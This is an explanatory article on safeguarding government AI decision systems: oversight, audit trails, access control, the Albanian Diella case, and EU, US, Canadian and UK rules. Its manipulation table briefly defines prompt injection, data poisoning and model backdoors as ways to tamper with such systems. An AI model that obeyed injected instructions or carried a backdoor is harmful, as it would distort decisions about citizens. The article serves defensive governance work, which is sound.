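# Protecting government AI decision systems from manipulation: human oversight, audit trails and access control

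## What government AI decision systems are and how they can be manipulated

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) when they decide who receives a benefit or a visa, which businesses to inspect, whether to release a detainee and which company wins a contract. A *government AI decision system* is software that uses AI to make such a decision, or to give an official a score, ranking, draft or recommendation to base it on. Some of these systems are statistical models that compute a number from a person's records. Others are language models, which produce text such as a summary of a file or a draft letter.

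US federal agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI by the end of 2024, more than double the number a year earlier, according to *The World's First AI-Powered Minister Tests the Future of Government* (Pillay, 2025). That count includes note-taking and summarising internal documents, so only some of these uses involve decisions about particular people or firms.

*Manipulation*, or tampering, means deliberately changing a system's inputs, data, model, settings or records so that decisions depart from the rules lawfully adopted for it. An official who takes a bribe can distort the cases they handle, but someone who changes a setting in a shared system can distort every later case, in every office that uses it. The officials who sign the results may not know. Human oversight, audit trails and access control are the main safeguards against manipulation.

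### Deciding and advising

Government AI systems can make decisions themselves or advise officials. A speed camera system makes the decision when its software matches a number plate to an owner and posts the fine without an official checking it. Software that ranks a city's restaurants by likely hygiene problems advises an inspector, who chooses from the list. Many systems fall between the two. In a benefits office, for example, the program may draft the refusal letter and a caseworker may press "send". Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies government AI, told Pillay that scrutiny should increase with how far the system acts alone and how much is at stake ("a $10 fine is different from 10 years in jail").

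Manipulation can change outcomes even at the advice end of the first scale. Suppose the city has 2,000 restaurants and its inspectors have time for 200. If someone moves one restaurant from 150th place on the list to 250th, no inspector will visit it, even though the inspectors keep their full legal power over it. Nobody has refused to visit the restaurant, and nobody has a reason to ask about one that far down the list.

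Officials may accept an AI system's draft decision partly because it is easier than rejecting it. Accepting takes a click, while rejecting means reopening the file, writing reasons and perhaps explaining to a manager why the day's cases are late. Officials may also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In *Government by AI* (2025), a comment published by the anti-corruption research centre U4, the adviser Daniel Sejerøe Hausenkamph argues that this tendency can even help where a system applies consistent and transparent rules, because it leaves officials less room for favours. But it can also hide corruption when nobody feels able to dispute the system's calculation.

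The information an official sees also matters. The EU's Institute for Security Studies, EUISS (2025), argued that a system that sorts, prioritises and frames information makes countless "micro-decisions" beyond direct political oversight, and that these end up guiding politicians' choices. This argument isn't based on measurements of how often officials follow such outputs, but it is still a good reason not to count a signature as a check. *Human review* in the full sense is examination of a system's output by a person with the information, time and authority to reject it.

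### One claim and the parts it passes through

A tenant who has lost her job applies for housing benefit. Her *application* consists of the form, a payslip and the lease. The software adds *stored data* on her earnings, from the tax office, and on her household, from the population register. Stored data also include the thousands of past claims from which the *model* learned. The model is the component that turns the application and stored data into a result, here an estimate of the risk that the claim is false.

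*Configuration* is the settings that steer a system without retraining it, such as thresholds, weights, rule tables and the standing instructions to a language model. In this office, one threshold sends any claim with a risk score above 0.70 to the fraud team and holds back payment in the meantime. The *output* for the tenant is a score of 0.74 and a two-line summary. A caseworker reads it and makes the *official's decision* to suspend the payment. The *audit trail* records what the system received and produced, which version ran, who decided and who changed what.

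If the threshold is set at 0.75, the same tenant gets her money. The system doesn't flag her claim, so the caseworker has no reason to look further. Different people can manipulate other parts of the system.

| Part | What manipulation would look like | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Forging a payslip; hiding text in a document that a language model treats as an instruction rather than as material to assess (*prompt injection*) | Applicants and their helpers; staff who scan or type in files |
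| Stored data | Altering an income or a blacklist entry; corrupting training or reference data so that the system learns or retrieves something false (*data poisoning*) | Registry staff and database administrators; agencies that supply data; attackers with stolen passwords; applicants, where old applications become training data |
| Model | Swapping in an altered version; planting hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present (a *backdoor*) | The supplier's engineers; staff who retrain or install the model; attackers who get into the supplier's updates |
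| Configuration | Moving a threshold, adding an exemption or rewriting a standing instruction without authority | System administrators; the supplier's support staff; senior officials who can give either of them orders |
| Output | Changing a score on its way to the official's screen; rerunning a case until a convenient result appears | Staff who run the system; suppliers; attackers inside the network |
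| Official's decision | Bribing or pressing the official to wave a result through, or to override a sound one | Caseworkers; their superiors; applicants and bidders with money or threats |
| Record | Deleting or backdating entries; switching off the logging | Log administrators; the officials they answer to; attackers with an administrator's password |

Applicants are the most numerous group and can usually do the least, since they control only what they submit. They can do more if they learn how the system evaluates submissions. Hausenkamph imagines bidders asking a tender chatbot what to avoid if they want to win, then shaping their offers around the answers. Staff have legitimate access and know which settings matter. In one of the U4 piece's fictional cases, a police officer working on a corruption case seeks unauthorised access to an AI system's detection and prediction results. Viewing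 the results changes no decision, but sharing them could threaten people's privacy and erode public trust.

Senior officials may have no password, but they don't need one if they can instruct someone who has one. Suppliers have access to the model whenever they update it, and a system can have a chain of suppliers, as when a public agency adapts one company's model and runs it on another's servers. EU law calls the body that develops a system, or has it developed, the *provider*, and the body that uses it the *deployer*, and one agency can be both. Outside attackers have to use someone else's access. For a government assistant that handles sensitive data, EUISS expects them to try deceiving staff, using compromised passwords, injecting prompts, or entering through the internal connections that government programs use to exchange data.

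The record differs from the other six parts because it should show any change made to them. An insider who changes the threshold and wants to stay hidden must also tamper with the record. An administrator who controls both already has the access to do this.

### Telling manipulation from error, bias and policy

Suppose the benefits office's threshold drops from 0.70 to 0.60, and payments stop for several hundred more households. If the ministry adopted a stricter rule, published it and told the administrator to enter it, this is a lawful policy change, even if it is harsh. If the administrator mistyped the number, it is an error. If a manager phoned and asked for 0.60 in one neighbourhood whose residents had been protesting, it is manipulation, similar to what officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou did in 2022 when they turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red.

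The settings file could look much the same in all three cases. An engineer who inspects it can tell that the number changed, and perhaps when. To learn which of the three happened, somebody has to find out who asked for the change, under what rule, and who approved it. A log of technical events that doesn't record the legal basis for a change is not enough to tell the cases apart.

A system can be biased without anyone altering it. If investigators have mostly searched two districts, a model that learned from their cases will tend to score residents of those districts as riskier, even if nobody intended it. Hausenkamph gives two examples from procurement. A system that learned only from prosecuted corruption cases may overlook the kinds that went undetected, and one that learned from politically motivated sanctions may keep reproducing them. Bias can do as much harm as deliberate tampering,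 but it needs a different remedy. Restoring yesterday's version of a model undoes tampering that happened today but doesn't remove bias the model already had.

Some cases are hard to classify as manipulation. A manager who discovers a bias and keeps it because it suits him has changed nothing, and arguably falls outside the definition until he blocks or falsifies a correction. Tender criteria that officials wrote to fit one company are also difficult, because the software may apply them perfectly and the fault lies in how they were chosen. Establishing intent usually takes an investigation, so it makes sense for a public body to respond to every unauthorised change in the same way at first, by stopping it and preserving the evidence, and to determine the motive later.

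### What safeguards are for

Safeguards can prevent manipulation, make it visible, or make it reversible. Prevention begins with access control, which limits who can reach each part of the system. *Separation of duties* divides a sensitive action among several people so that no one can complete it alone. *Change control* is the procedure by which staff propose, test, approve, record and release changes. These preventive measures work best against people who should have no access, less well against people with legitimate access, and worst against a superior who can instruct everyone who shares a divided duty.

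Those harder cases call for visibility. A *tamper-evident* record lets others detect an alteration afterwards, though it may not prevent one. A common tool is the *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file or record, which changes if the content changes. Suppose the benefits office gives an outside auditor the hash of its settings file on Monday, and an administrator moves the threshold on Wednesday. If the auditor computes the file's hash again on Friday, it will not match the stored one. The auditor will know that the file has changed, but not who changed it or why. If the administrator also replaced the stored hash, the comparison would not reveal the change.

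To reverse the effects of manipulation, an agency needs earlier versions of the model, data and settings, and records that identify every decision the altered version affected. It can then decide a tenant's claim again and pay the arrears, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime or give back two weeks spent in detention. Decisions that are harder to undo therefore need stronger safeguards before they take effect.

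### Albania's Diella

Albania has made the best-known attempt to base a political promise on such a system. Diella (the name means "sun") started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the national portal for public services. By that September, it had handled 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents carried its digital stamp, according to government figures reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

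On 11 September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the AI system Diella as a minister. According to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025), it was to manage and award all public contracts and eliminate human involvement in the bidding, making the process "100% free of corruption". The government soon softened its tone, and the speech that Rama had screened in parliament on 18 September described the avatar as "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Semini, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, 2025). Rama has also said that his government is not delegating final decisions to the system (El País, *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate*, 2026).

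Diella's legal status was more limited than the announcement suggested. Decree no. 331 of 12 September appointed Rama as prime minister, and decree no. 333 of 15 September appointed his cabinet. Both made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The list of ministers did not include Diella, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Rama is therefore accountable for the system's operation, but he also heads the government whose contracts it is supposed to keep free of corruption, which leaves it exposed to orders from the top.

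A more concrete plan emerged in October 2025, when Pillay reported that officials meant to use Diella at four stages of a tender:

- drafting the terms of reference, which describe what the state wants to buy
- specifying who is eligible to bid
- setting an upper limit on the price
- verifying that the documents bidders submit are valid

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with Microsoft by further training a version of OpenAI's GPT model. A human procurement expert would sign off on Diella's recommendation at each stage. Enio Kaso, AKSHI's director of AI, said that "everything is technically logged and monitored".

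The list does not include choosing the winner, so on paper Diella had gone from deciding to advising within a month. But much of what decides a tender happens in those four stages, before anyone compares offers. The eligibility criteria can exclude a company, and the price limit rules out any company whose honest costs exceed it. Anyone able to influence the drafts of either could favour a bidder without touching the award, unless the expert who signs off knows the market well enough to notice and has the standing to object.

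Critics complained that the government had not specified how humans would oversee the system or how it would be protected. At the time of the announcement, The Decoder's *Albania turns to AI in fight against corruption in public contracts* said that the extent of human oversight was unclear and that the system was vulnerable to bias and manipulation. A month later, DW found that the government had given no details of the training data, the code or the human supervision. Georg Neumann of the Open Contracting Partnership, a civil society group working on procurement, told Pillay that there had been very little transparency about what the AI was presenting.

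Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, wrote in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that interference in the code or poisoned training data could favour chosen bidders "without leaving a trace". He was writing two weeks after the announcement, assumed that Diella would help select bids, and offered no evidence that anyone had done this. Whether interference would leave a trace depends on who keeps the logs. Kaso said the logs exist, but Pillay names no body outside AKSHI that would hold or check them.

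A year on, there was still no working procurement system to examine. In September 2026 Reida Kashta, head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that the technical specifications had only just reached the end of drafting, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Diella's documented work is still as an assistant on e-Albania, and its safeguards can so far be judged only as promises.

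In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutor, SPAK, announced that it had placed the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), citing an inquiry by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported that by August 2026 both faced charges of violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, but prosecutors had not indicted anyone. In October the former director still had to report to the prosecutors twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*. The charges remain allegations, and the contracts for developing Diella are not among the suspect tenders. El País (Uruguay) reported no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing.

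The alleged methods still matter for the system's design. SPAK suspects the two managers of favouring companies through unlawfully established criteria, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, and Diella is meant to help write tender criteria. Prosecutors also suspect that members of the group had a technology entrepreneur kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If that is true, they interfered with the appeals process, which can reverse a decision, and no safeguard inside the software would have stopped them. Erjon Curraj, a specialist in digital transformation, asked in an interview summarised in 24 Ore's *OCCRP* who controls the data and who guarantees their integrity.

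Albania's Constitutional Court has since given part of an answer. On 8 October 2026, it rejected a request from thirty-nine opposition deputies to strike down the relevant parts of the two decrees, and it published its reasons on 9 November. It described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and held that responsibility for anything done through AI stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power. Radio Nacional reported that, according to the court's reasons, public institutions need a clear and foreseeable legal framework for such systems, human and institutional oversight, cybersecurity, and the ability to suspend a system if its data may have been manipulated or compromised. The court did not assess whether Diella meets these requirements. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the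 case without examining the merits, over the dissent of two judges who wanted to examine them.

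## Working out which rules apply and how strict they are

Albania's Constitutional Court wanted a clear legal framework for government AI. Several other governments already have one. Under these frameworks, a public body has to work out whether the rules bind it, whether they cover the system it wants to use, and how strict they are for that system. The strictest duties generally apply to systems that seriously affect people. None of these governments made the risk of manipulation the main test, so a system that many people would like to tamper with can still fall under lenient rules.

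The EU's AI Act is a statute. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is an administrative instrument that binds federal departments. US federal agencies follow the Executive Office of the President's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), and its companion on buying AI, M-25-22. In the UK, the main legal duties come from data protection law.

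| Regime | Who must follow it | What triggers the strict duties | Human oversight | Logging | Tampering | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers, public and private, at every level of government; not for defence or national security | A use on the Act's list, or AI in certain regulated products | Yes (Article 14) | Yes (Article 12) | Yes (Article 15) | National market surveillance authorities |
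| Canada's directive | About 97 federal institutions | A questionnaire score that places the system in Level I, II, III or IV | Depends on the level | Departments must document decisions; audit trails earn points in the questionnaire | Partly, through security assessments and a question about malicious actors | Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, by administrative means |
| US M-25-21 | Federal executive agencies; not for national security systems | AI output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Yes | Traceability "where possible" | Partly: monitoring must be able to detect changes after deployment | Each agency's Chief AI Officer, with review by the White House budget office |
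| UK data protection law | Organisations that process personal data, public and private | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes, on request | Not in the articles on automated decisions | Through the general duty to keep data secure | Information Commissioner's Office |

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The AI Act applies to local as well as national authorities. A system is *high-risk* mainly if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The list includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, as well as certain uses in policing, visas, asylum, border control and the courts. It would most likely cover the housing-benefit office's fraud score from the earlier example. It would not cover a city's system for ranking restaurants for inspection, or an agency's use of AI to draft tender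 criteria, although bidders have an obvious motive to tamper with the latter.

Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption. Estimating from a tenant's records whether her claim is false is profiling, so the benefits office could not use the exemption.

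The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date applies to the uses in Annex III, which include most public decisions about individuals. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

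Under Article 111 of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers and deployers of systems that public authorities already use have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant design change brings the duties forward. A public body that plans around 2030 should confirm the date in the amended text. It should also keep a record of design changes, because without one it may be unable to show that the longer period still applies.

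Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. But each member state decides whether and how much its authorities can fine public bodies, so a ministry could face a large fine in one country and none in another for the same breach.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

Under the US memorandum, AI is *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to public programmes or safety. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of this category, because what matters is how much the decision depends on the output. If caseworkers suspend payments because the software has flagged a claim, the flag is a principal basis for the suspension. If they see a score alongside ten other pieces of information,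 an agency could argue that the score is not a principal basis, and there is no numerical test to settle this.

To limit such arguments, the memo presumes that certain purposes are high-impact, including determining eligibility for benefits, detecting benefit fraud, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country, and deciding on bail, parole and pretrial detention. An agency official can rebut the presumption for a particular use, but must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary. Evaluating tenders is not on the list, so a contracting agency would have to apply the general definition itself.

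The US memo's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Canada's directive covers such software if it replaces or assists an official's judgment. A table of rules that ranks benefit claims could therefore need special safeguards under the directive but not under the memo, even though someone who edits the table can distort decisions in either country.

Agencies have to carry out seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

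- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review
- monitoring once the system is in use
- training for the people who operate it
- human oversight
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

The monitoring requirement is the most relevant to manipulation. The Executive Office of the President requires agencies to design monitoring to detect changes to the system after deployment, but does not require them to keep a tamper-evident record of those changes. An agency could comply by comparing the system's performance from month to month, but this would miss a setting that someone changed for one neighbourhood and then changed back.

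Agencies had 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document these practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. Small, temporary pilot programmes are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable.

The Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice for a specific system. The officer must find in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably hamper critical agency operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report each waiver within 30 days to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issued the memo. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver or state that they have none, as far as law and government policy allow.

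A single official can waive a safeguard for a whole system. The written reasons and reporting make this harder to do quietly, but the official works for the agency head, who may want the waiver.

In *Who Governs Government AI*, Langevin (2026), an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, looked at how four agencies planned to handle waivers. Most agencies had published their compliance plans in September and October 2025. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration had not disclosed whether they had any waivers. The Department of Labor did not expect to grant any. Neither did the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., but it was still developing its policy for issuing and tracking them.

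These plans came before the April 2026 deadline, so they show what agencies intended to do, not whether they complied. Two of the agencies expect no waivers, but this tells us little about the other two, which run much more sensitive or widely shared systems. Earlier evidence also gives reason to doubt compliance. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under key federal AI rules and found that nearly half of agencies had not published a required inventory of their AI uses.

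Langevin objects mainly that the memo leaves each agency to design its own procedures. She expects well-funded agencies to build proper ones while small agencies struggle, including some whose systems affect poor people most. She also considers the grounds for waivers too permissive. She describes them loosely as impediments to "agency objectives", whereas the memo's test concerns critical operations. That test is still broad enough for an agency to interpret in its own favour.

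### The UK and Australia

Neither the UK nor Australia has an equivalent of the EU's list of high-risk uses. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Articles 22A to 22D, which cover automated decisions, to the country's data protection law. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on them. The law firm Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* describes a more relaxed position for decisions that involve no special category data, such as health or ethnicity, and stricter rules for those that do.

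For a public body, the result depends heavily on whether a person is meaningfully involved. The decision whether to suspend the tenant's payment falls outside these articles if a caseworker really makes it, but may fall inside them if the caseworker only clicks "accept". To know its legal position, an agency needs to know what that person does, not just that its organisation chart shows a human at the end of the process. Central government departments must also publish records about certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The standard helps outsiders learn that a system exists but does not control who can change it.

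Australia's federal agencies follow an administrative policy from the Digital Transformation Agency, the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*. It requires them to name accountable officials and publish statements about their use of AI. A revised version, in force since December 2025, also requires impact assessments for certain uses.

### Who is covered in Canada

Canada has the most detailed method for deciding how strict the rules should be. Its directive, which sets the main federal rules on automated decisions, covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which administers federal taxes, because of the agency's own statute. It doesn't cover the armed forces either. Departments that use national security systems should follow as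 much of the directive as they can without harming security.

Within those institutions, the directive applies when a system makes an administrative decision or helps an officer make one, even if it only shows the officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. It does not cover software that only calculates a published price or checks a clear legal condition, such as whether someone is at least 18.

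Systems from before April 2020 become subject to the directive only when a department significantly modifies them. Security patches, a move to another host and retraining with no significant effect on how the system works don't count as significant modifications. The Government of Canada's examples don't mention thresholds, but its general test is whether a change in scope or functionality could affect the decision. Lowering the benefits office's fraud threshold arguably meets that test. A department that treats such changes as routine maintenance could avoid a new assessment.

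### How Canada's score works

Each department completes a questionnaire about its system. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Add up the answers to 65 risk questions. This gives the *raw impact score*, with a maximum of 169. Questions about data contribute up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52.
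2. Add up the answers to 41 questions about safeguards and consultation. This gives the *mitigation score*, with a maximum of 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which is 61.6 points, subtract 15% from the raw score. Otherwise leave the raw score as it is. The result is the *current score*.
4. Express the score as a percentage and find its level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and 76% or more is Level IV.

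Suppose a federal benefits system has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of 169 and puts it in Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, it can subtract 13.5 from the raw score. The current score is then 76.5, or 45%, which puts the system in Level II. This assumes that the final percentage is based on the current score. The guidance isn't explicit about this, but the current score has no other evident purpose.

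The change matters because the level determines the duties. In the 2023 text of the directive, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while a system at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement. Unlike Level II, Level III also requires approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official. So a department can remove the duty to have a human decide by earning points for safeguards, including audit trails.

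The same thing can happen at each boundary between levels. The ranges below follow from the formula. A raw score just outside them may also change level, depending on how the tool rounds.

| Raw score | Level without the deduction | Level with it | Examples of duties that fall away (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 to 49 | II | I | Expert peer review; notice to the people affected |
| 87 to 99 | III | II | Final decision by a human; approval by the deputy head |
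| 129 to 149 | IV | III | Approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

About a third of the possible raw scores in Level III are low enough for the deduction to move them into Level II.

### Should safeguards lower the level?

The deduction gives departments a reason to build safeguards early, but it is hard to earn. A department can miss only 15 of the 77 mitigation points and still qualify, so good audit trails alone would not be enough. Having a human make the final decision is also imperfect protection, since an official with automation bias may approve a manipulated result.

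But the two scores measure different things. The raw score partly reflects how long the harm from a decision could last and whether anyone can reverse it. An audit trail may help an investigator discover that somebody changed a threshold, but it does not shorten an eviction. A human who must make the final decision can at least refuse before the harm occurs. It would be safer to reward a department for its audit trails while still requiring a human to make the final decision.

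The points are also interchangeable. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77, so a department could consult nobody, earn 62 of the 67 points for other safeguards and still qualify for the deduction.

The closest thing to an official answer is in the tool's guidance, where the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat states that implementing the required measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". It adds that a level can change only through a new assessment with updated information. The first statement seems to contradict the formula, but the two are compatible if the guidance means that a department cannot lower its level merely by carrying out the required measures, but can answer the questionnaire again and have the new safeguards counted.

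Departments have an opportunity to do this because they must complete the assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes into use. A project could be rated Level III the first time and Level II the second, even though its effects on the public had not changed.

The government has amended the directive since 2023. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), still required a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. For Levels I and II, it added that people take part in quality assurance and can override the system. It also put the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme in charge of approving systems at those levels, and removed the section on the consequences of non-compliance.

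According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendments took effect on 24 June 2025, and their aims included stronger senior-level accountability and better testing. The tool's May 2026 guidance still lists the extent of human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level. The loophole therefore very probably remains, though a power to override would make it less serious. A department near the boundary between two levels should check the adopted wording of Appendix C, which sets out the duties for each level, before it removes a human decision.

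Published assessments show some of these rules in practice. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system that helps officers prioritize active claims. Its mitigation score was 29, and its raw and current scores were both 30, so the department received no deduction, but the system was in Level I anyway. Another assessment with the same title, for a backlog-reduction project, requires peer review but allows decisions without direct human involvement, the combination that the 2023 directive prescribes for Level II. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* also assigned Level II to a planned AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases. These examples confirm that the levels have practical consequences, but they don't show that any department has used the deduction to move from Level III to Level II.

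### Protecting the classification itself

Someone who wants to weaken the safeguards on a system may be able to do so without touching it, by getting it classified as less serious. In each of these regimes, an organisation with an interest in the result makes the first classification decision: the provider under the EU's exemption, the agency in the United States, and the department in Canada. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that Canada's process relies on self-assessment, as do similar tools in Dubai and Ghana.

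Another weakness of Canada's instructions is that a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for something it can't confirm, but it isn't cautious for questions about risk. The 2025 version of the questionnaire, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), includes a question about whether the system could be at heightened risk of exploitation by malicious actors. A team that has never looked into this would presumably answer as if the risk were low.

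There are some checks on the answers. Canadian departments must publish the final assessment and be prepared to supply evidence. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside review for Levels II, III and IV, but a project wrongly placed in Level I avoids it. The US memo requires agencies to track high-impact determinations centrally, and Chief AI Officers can reverse a decision that a use is not high-impact.

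A public body can add to these checks at little cost by having someone outside the programme approve the classification, keeping the evidence for each answer, and repeating the exercise whenever a threshold, the affected population or the role of the human reviewer changes. In Canada, the outside approver should calculate the level both with and without the deduction. If the two differ, the department can voluntarily keep the stricter duties.

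Bodies whose systems fall entirely outside the strict rules can do the same. The Government of Canada encourages departments to consider voluntary compliance for AI outside the directive's scope. Tender and inspection systems are good candidates because the people who would gain from a changed result are often easy to identify and may have money to bribe the staff who can change it.

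## Controlling who can change the system

A bribe to alter a tender or an inspection list only works if the person who takes it can make the change. To protect such a system, a public body therefore has to know who can change it, and some do not. When the Netherlands Court of Audit (2022) examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies, it found that six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

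### Listing who has access

An organisation chart does not reliably show who can change a system. The settings screen of a benefits system may let only two managers change a threshold, while a database administrator can edit the same number in the table where the software stores it. The checklist in Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Dutch court's full report, includes a check on whether user accounts have direct access to the components underneath the application, because someone with that access could manipulate the database.

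A complete list would include:

- caseworkers, analysts and managers who use the system
- administrators of the software, the database, the servers and the logs
- the supplier's engineers, and those of any company further down the chain
- agencies that send in data
- *service accounts*, which programs use to log in to one another

For each entry, the agency should note what access the person or program has, why the job requires it, who approved it and when it ends. It can then reduce that access to the least the job needs. A caseworker needs to see a score and enter a decision, but not to change the score. A data scientist can train a new model on a copy of the data without being able to install the model. A supplier's support engineer can read error messages every day but enter the live system only when the agency grants access for a particular fault.

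Administrators are harder to restrict because their work requires broad powers. The Dutch auditors ask whether an organisation uses shared administrator accounts, and whether the number of these accounts is proportionate to the number of administrators. If five people share the login "admin", a log entry showing that "admin" changed the threshold doesn't identify which of them did it. The auditors also ask whether administrators use separate usernames for administration and ordinary work.

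Access has to end when people leave, and also when they change jobs, which is easier to overlook. If an engineer who writes changes to the fraud settings moves to the team that approves them and keeps her old rights, she can approve her own changes. An agency may not hear when a supplier's engineer resigns, so the contract should require the supplier to report it the same day. Regularly comparing the access list with the staff list will catch some cases that everyone missed.

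Creating an account should also require more than one person. An administrator who can open accounts alone could create one for a fictitious colleague, log in with it and approve his own change. The Dutch checklist therefore separates requesting, authorising and processing changes to accounts and access rights.

### One change from request to release

Suppose a benefits office sends every claim with a fraud score above 0.80 to its fraud team, and the head of fraud policy wants to lower the threshold to 0.75. Under separation of duties, the person who writes the change cannot approve it, and neither the writer nor the approvers can release it.

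| Step | Who acts | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Head of fraud policy | A signed request with the old and new values, the reason, the legal basis and the start date |
| Drafting | Configuration engineer | A new version of the settings file, with the altered line marked and a link to the request |
| Testing | A tester who did not write the change | Results for last month's claims under both thresholds, broken down by district and type of household |
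| Approval | Head of benefits operations, for the effect on claimants; a second engineer, for the file itself | Two dated approvals, each tied to the hash of that exact file |
| Release | Release manager | The time of release and the hash of the installed file |
| Follow-up | The tester and the head of fraud policy | A comparison of the first week's results with the test, and a decision to keep 0.75 or restore 0.80 |

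Approvers can use the test to see how many households a change would affect. If 300 of last month's 10,000 claims scored above 0.80 and 420 scored above 0.75, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 would send 120 more households to the fraud team, an increase of 40%, even though a 0.05 change looks minor on the request form. If most of those households live in one district, the head of operations can ask why before anyone loses a payment.

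The approvals apply to a particular file because a description of a change can be true but incomplete. If they applied only to the description, the engineer could obtain approval for the new threshold and then add a line exempting a friend's address. The release manager compares the hashes of the approved and installed files, and a mismatch stops the release. The office also keeps the previous file in case it needs to restore it. The Algemene Rekenkamer likewise wants organisations to be able to reverse a major change that turns out to harm people unjustly.

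The software should enforce these steps by refusing to install a file without two valid approvals. Otherwise, the office is relying on the engineer to keep his promise not to install unapproved files.

Emergencies need a faster route. If a faulty update starts flagging every claim at two o'clock on a Saturday morning, the engineer on call cannot wait for the head of operations. The office can give her an emergency account that:

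- opens only when she enters a reason
- alerts someone outside her team immediately
- records everything she does
- closes after four hours

A colleague then reviews the session on the next working day.

It also helps to limit what the emergency account can do. Restoring the last approved version or switching off the flags will deal with most faults of this kind. Neither requires a new threshold, so the account does not need the power to set one. Without that power, it is much less useful to someone who invents an emergency. If an office opens the account every week, its ordinary procedure is probably too slow.

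### Why settings need the same control as code

Settings are an attractive target for tampering because they are easy to adjust. Moving the threshold to 0.75 sends 120 more households to the fraud team without altering the code, so a reviewer who checks only the code would miss the change.

Raising the threshold for review can be harder to notice than lowering it, because households that lose a payment may complain, but people who receive money they should not have will keep quiet. The Algemene Rekenkamer reports that in the Dutch COVID-19 scheme for businesses' fixed costs, the software automatically approved applications that its risk model marked as low-risk, and the money arrived within five days. No official looked at those applications. Anyone who could loosen the settings of such a model could let false claims through without deceiving or bribing a caseworker.

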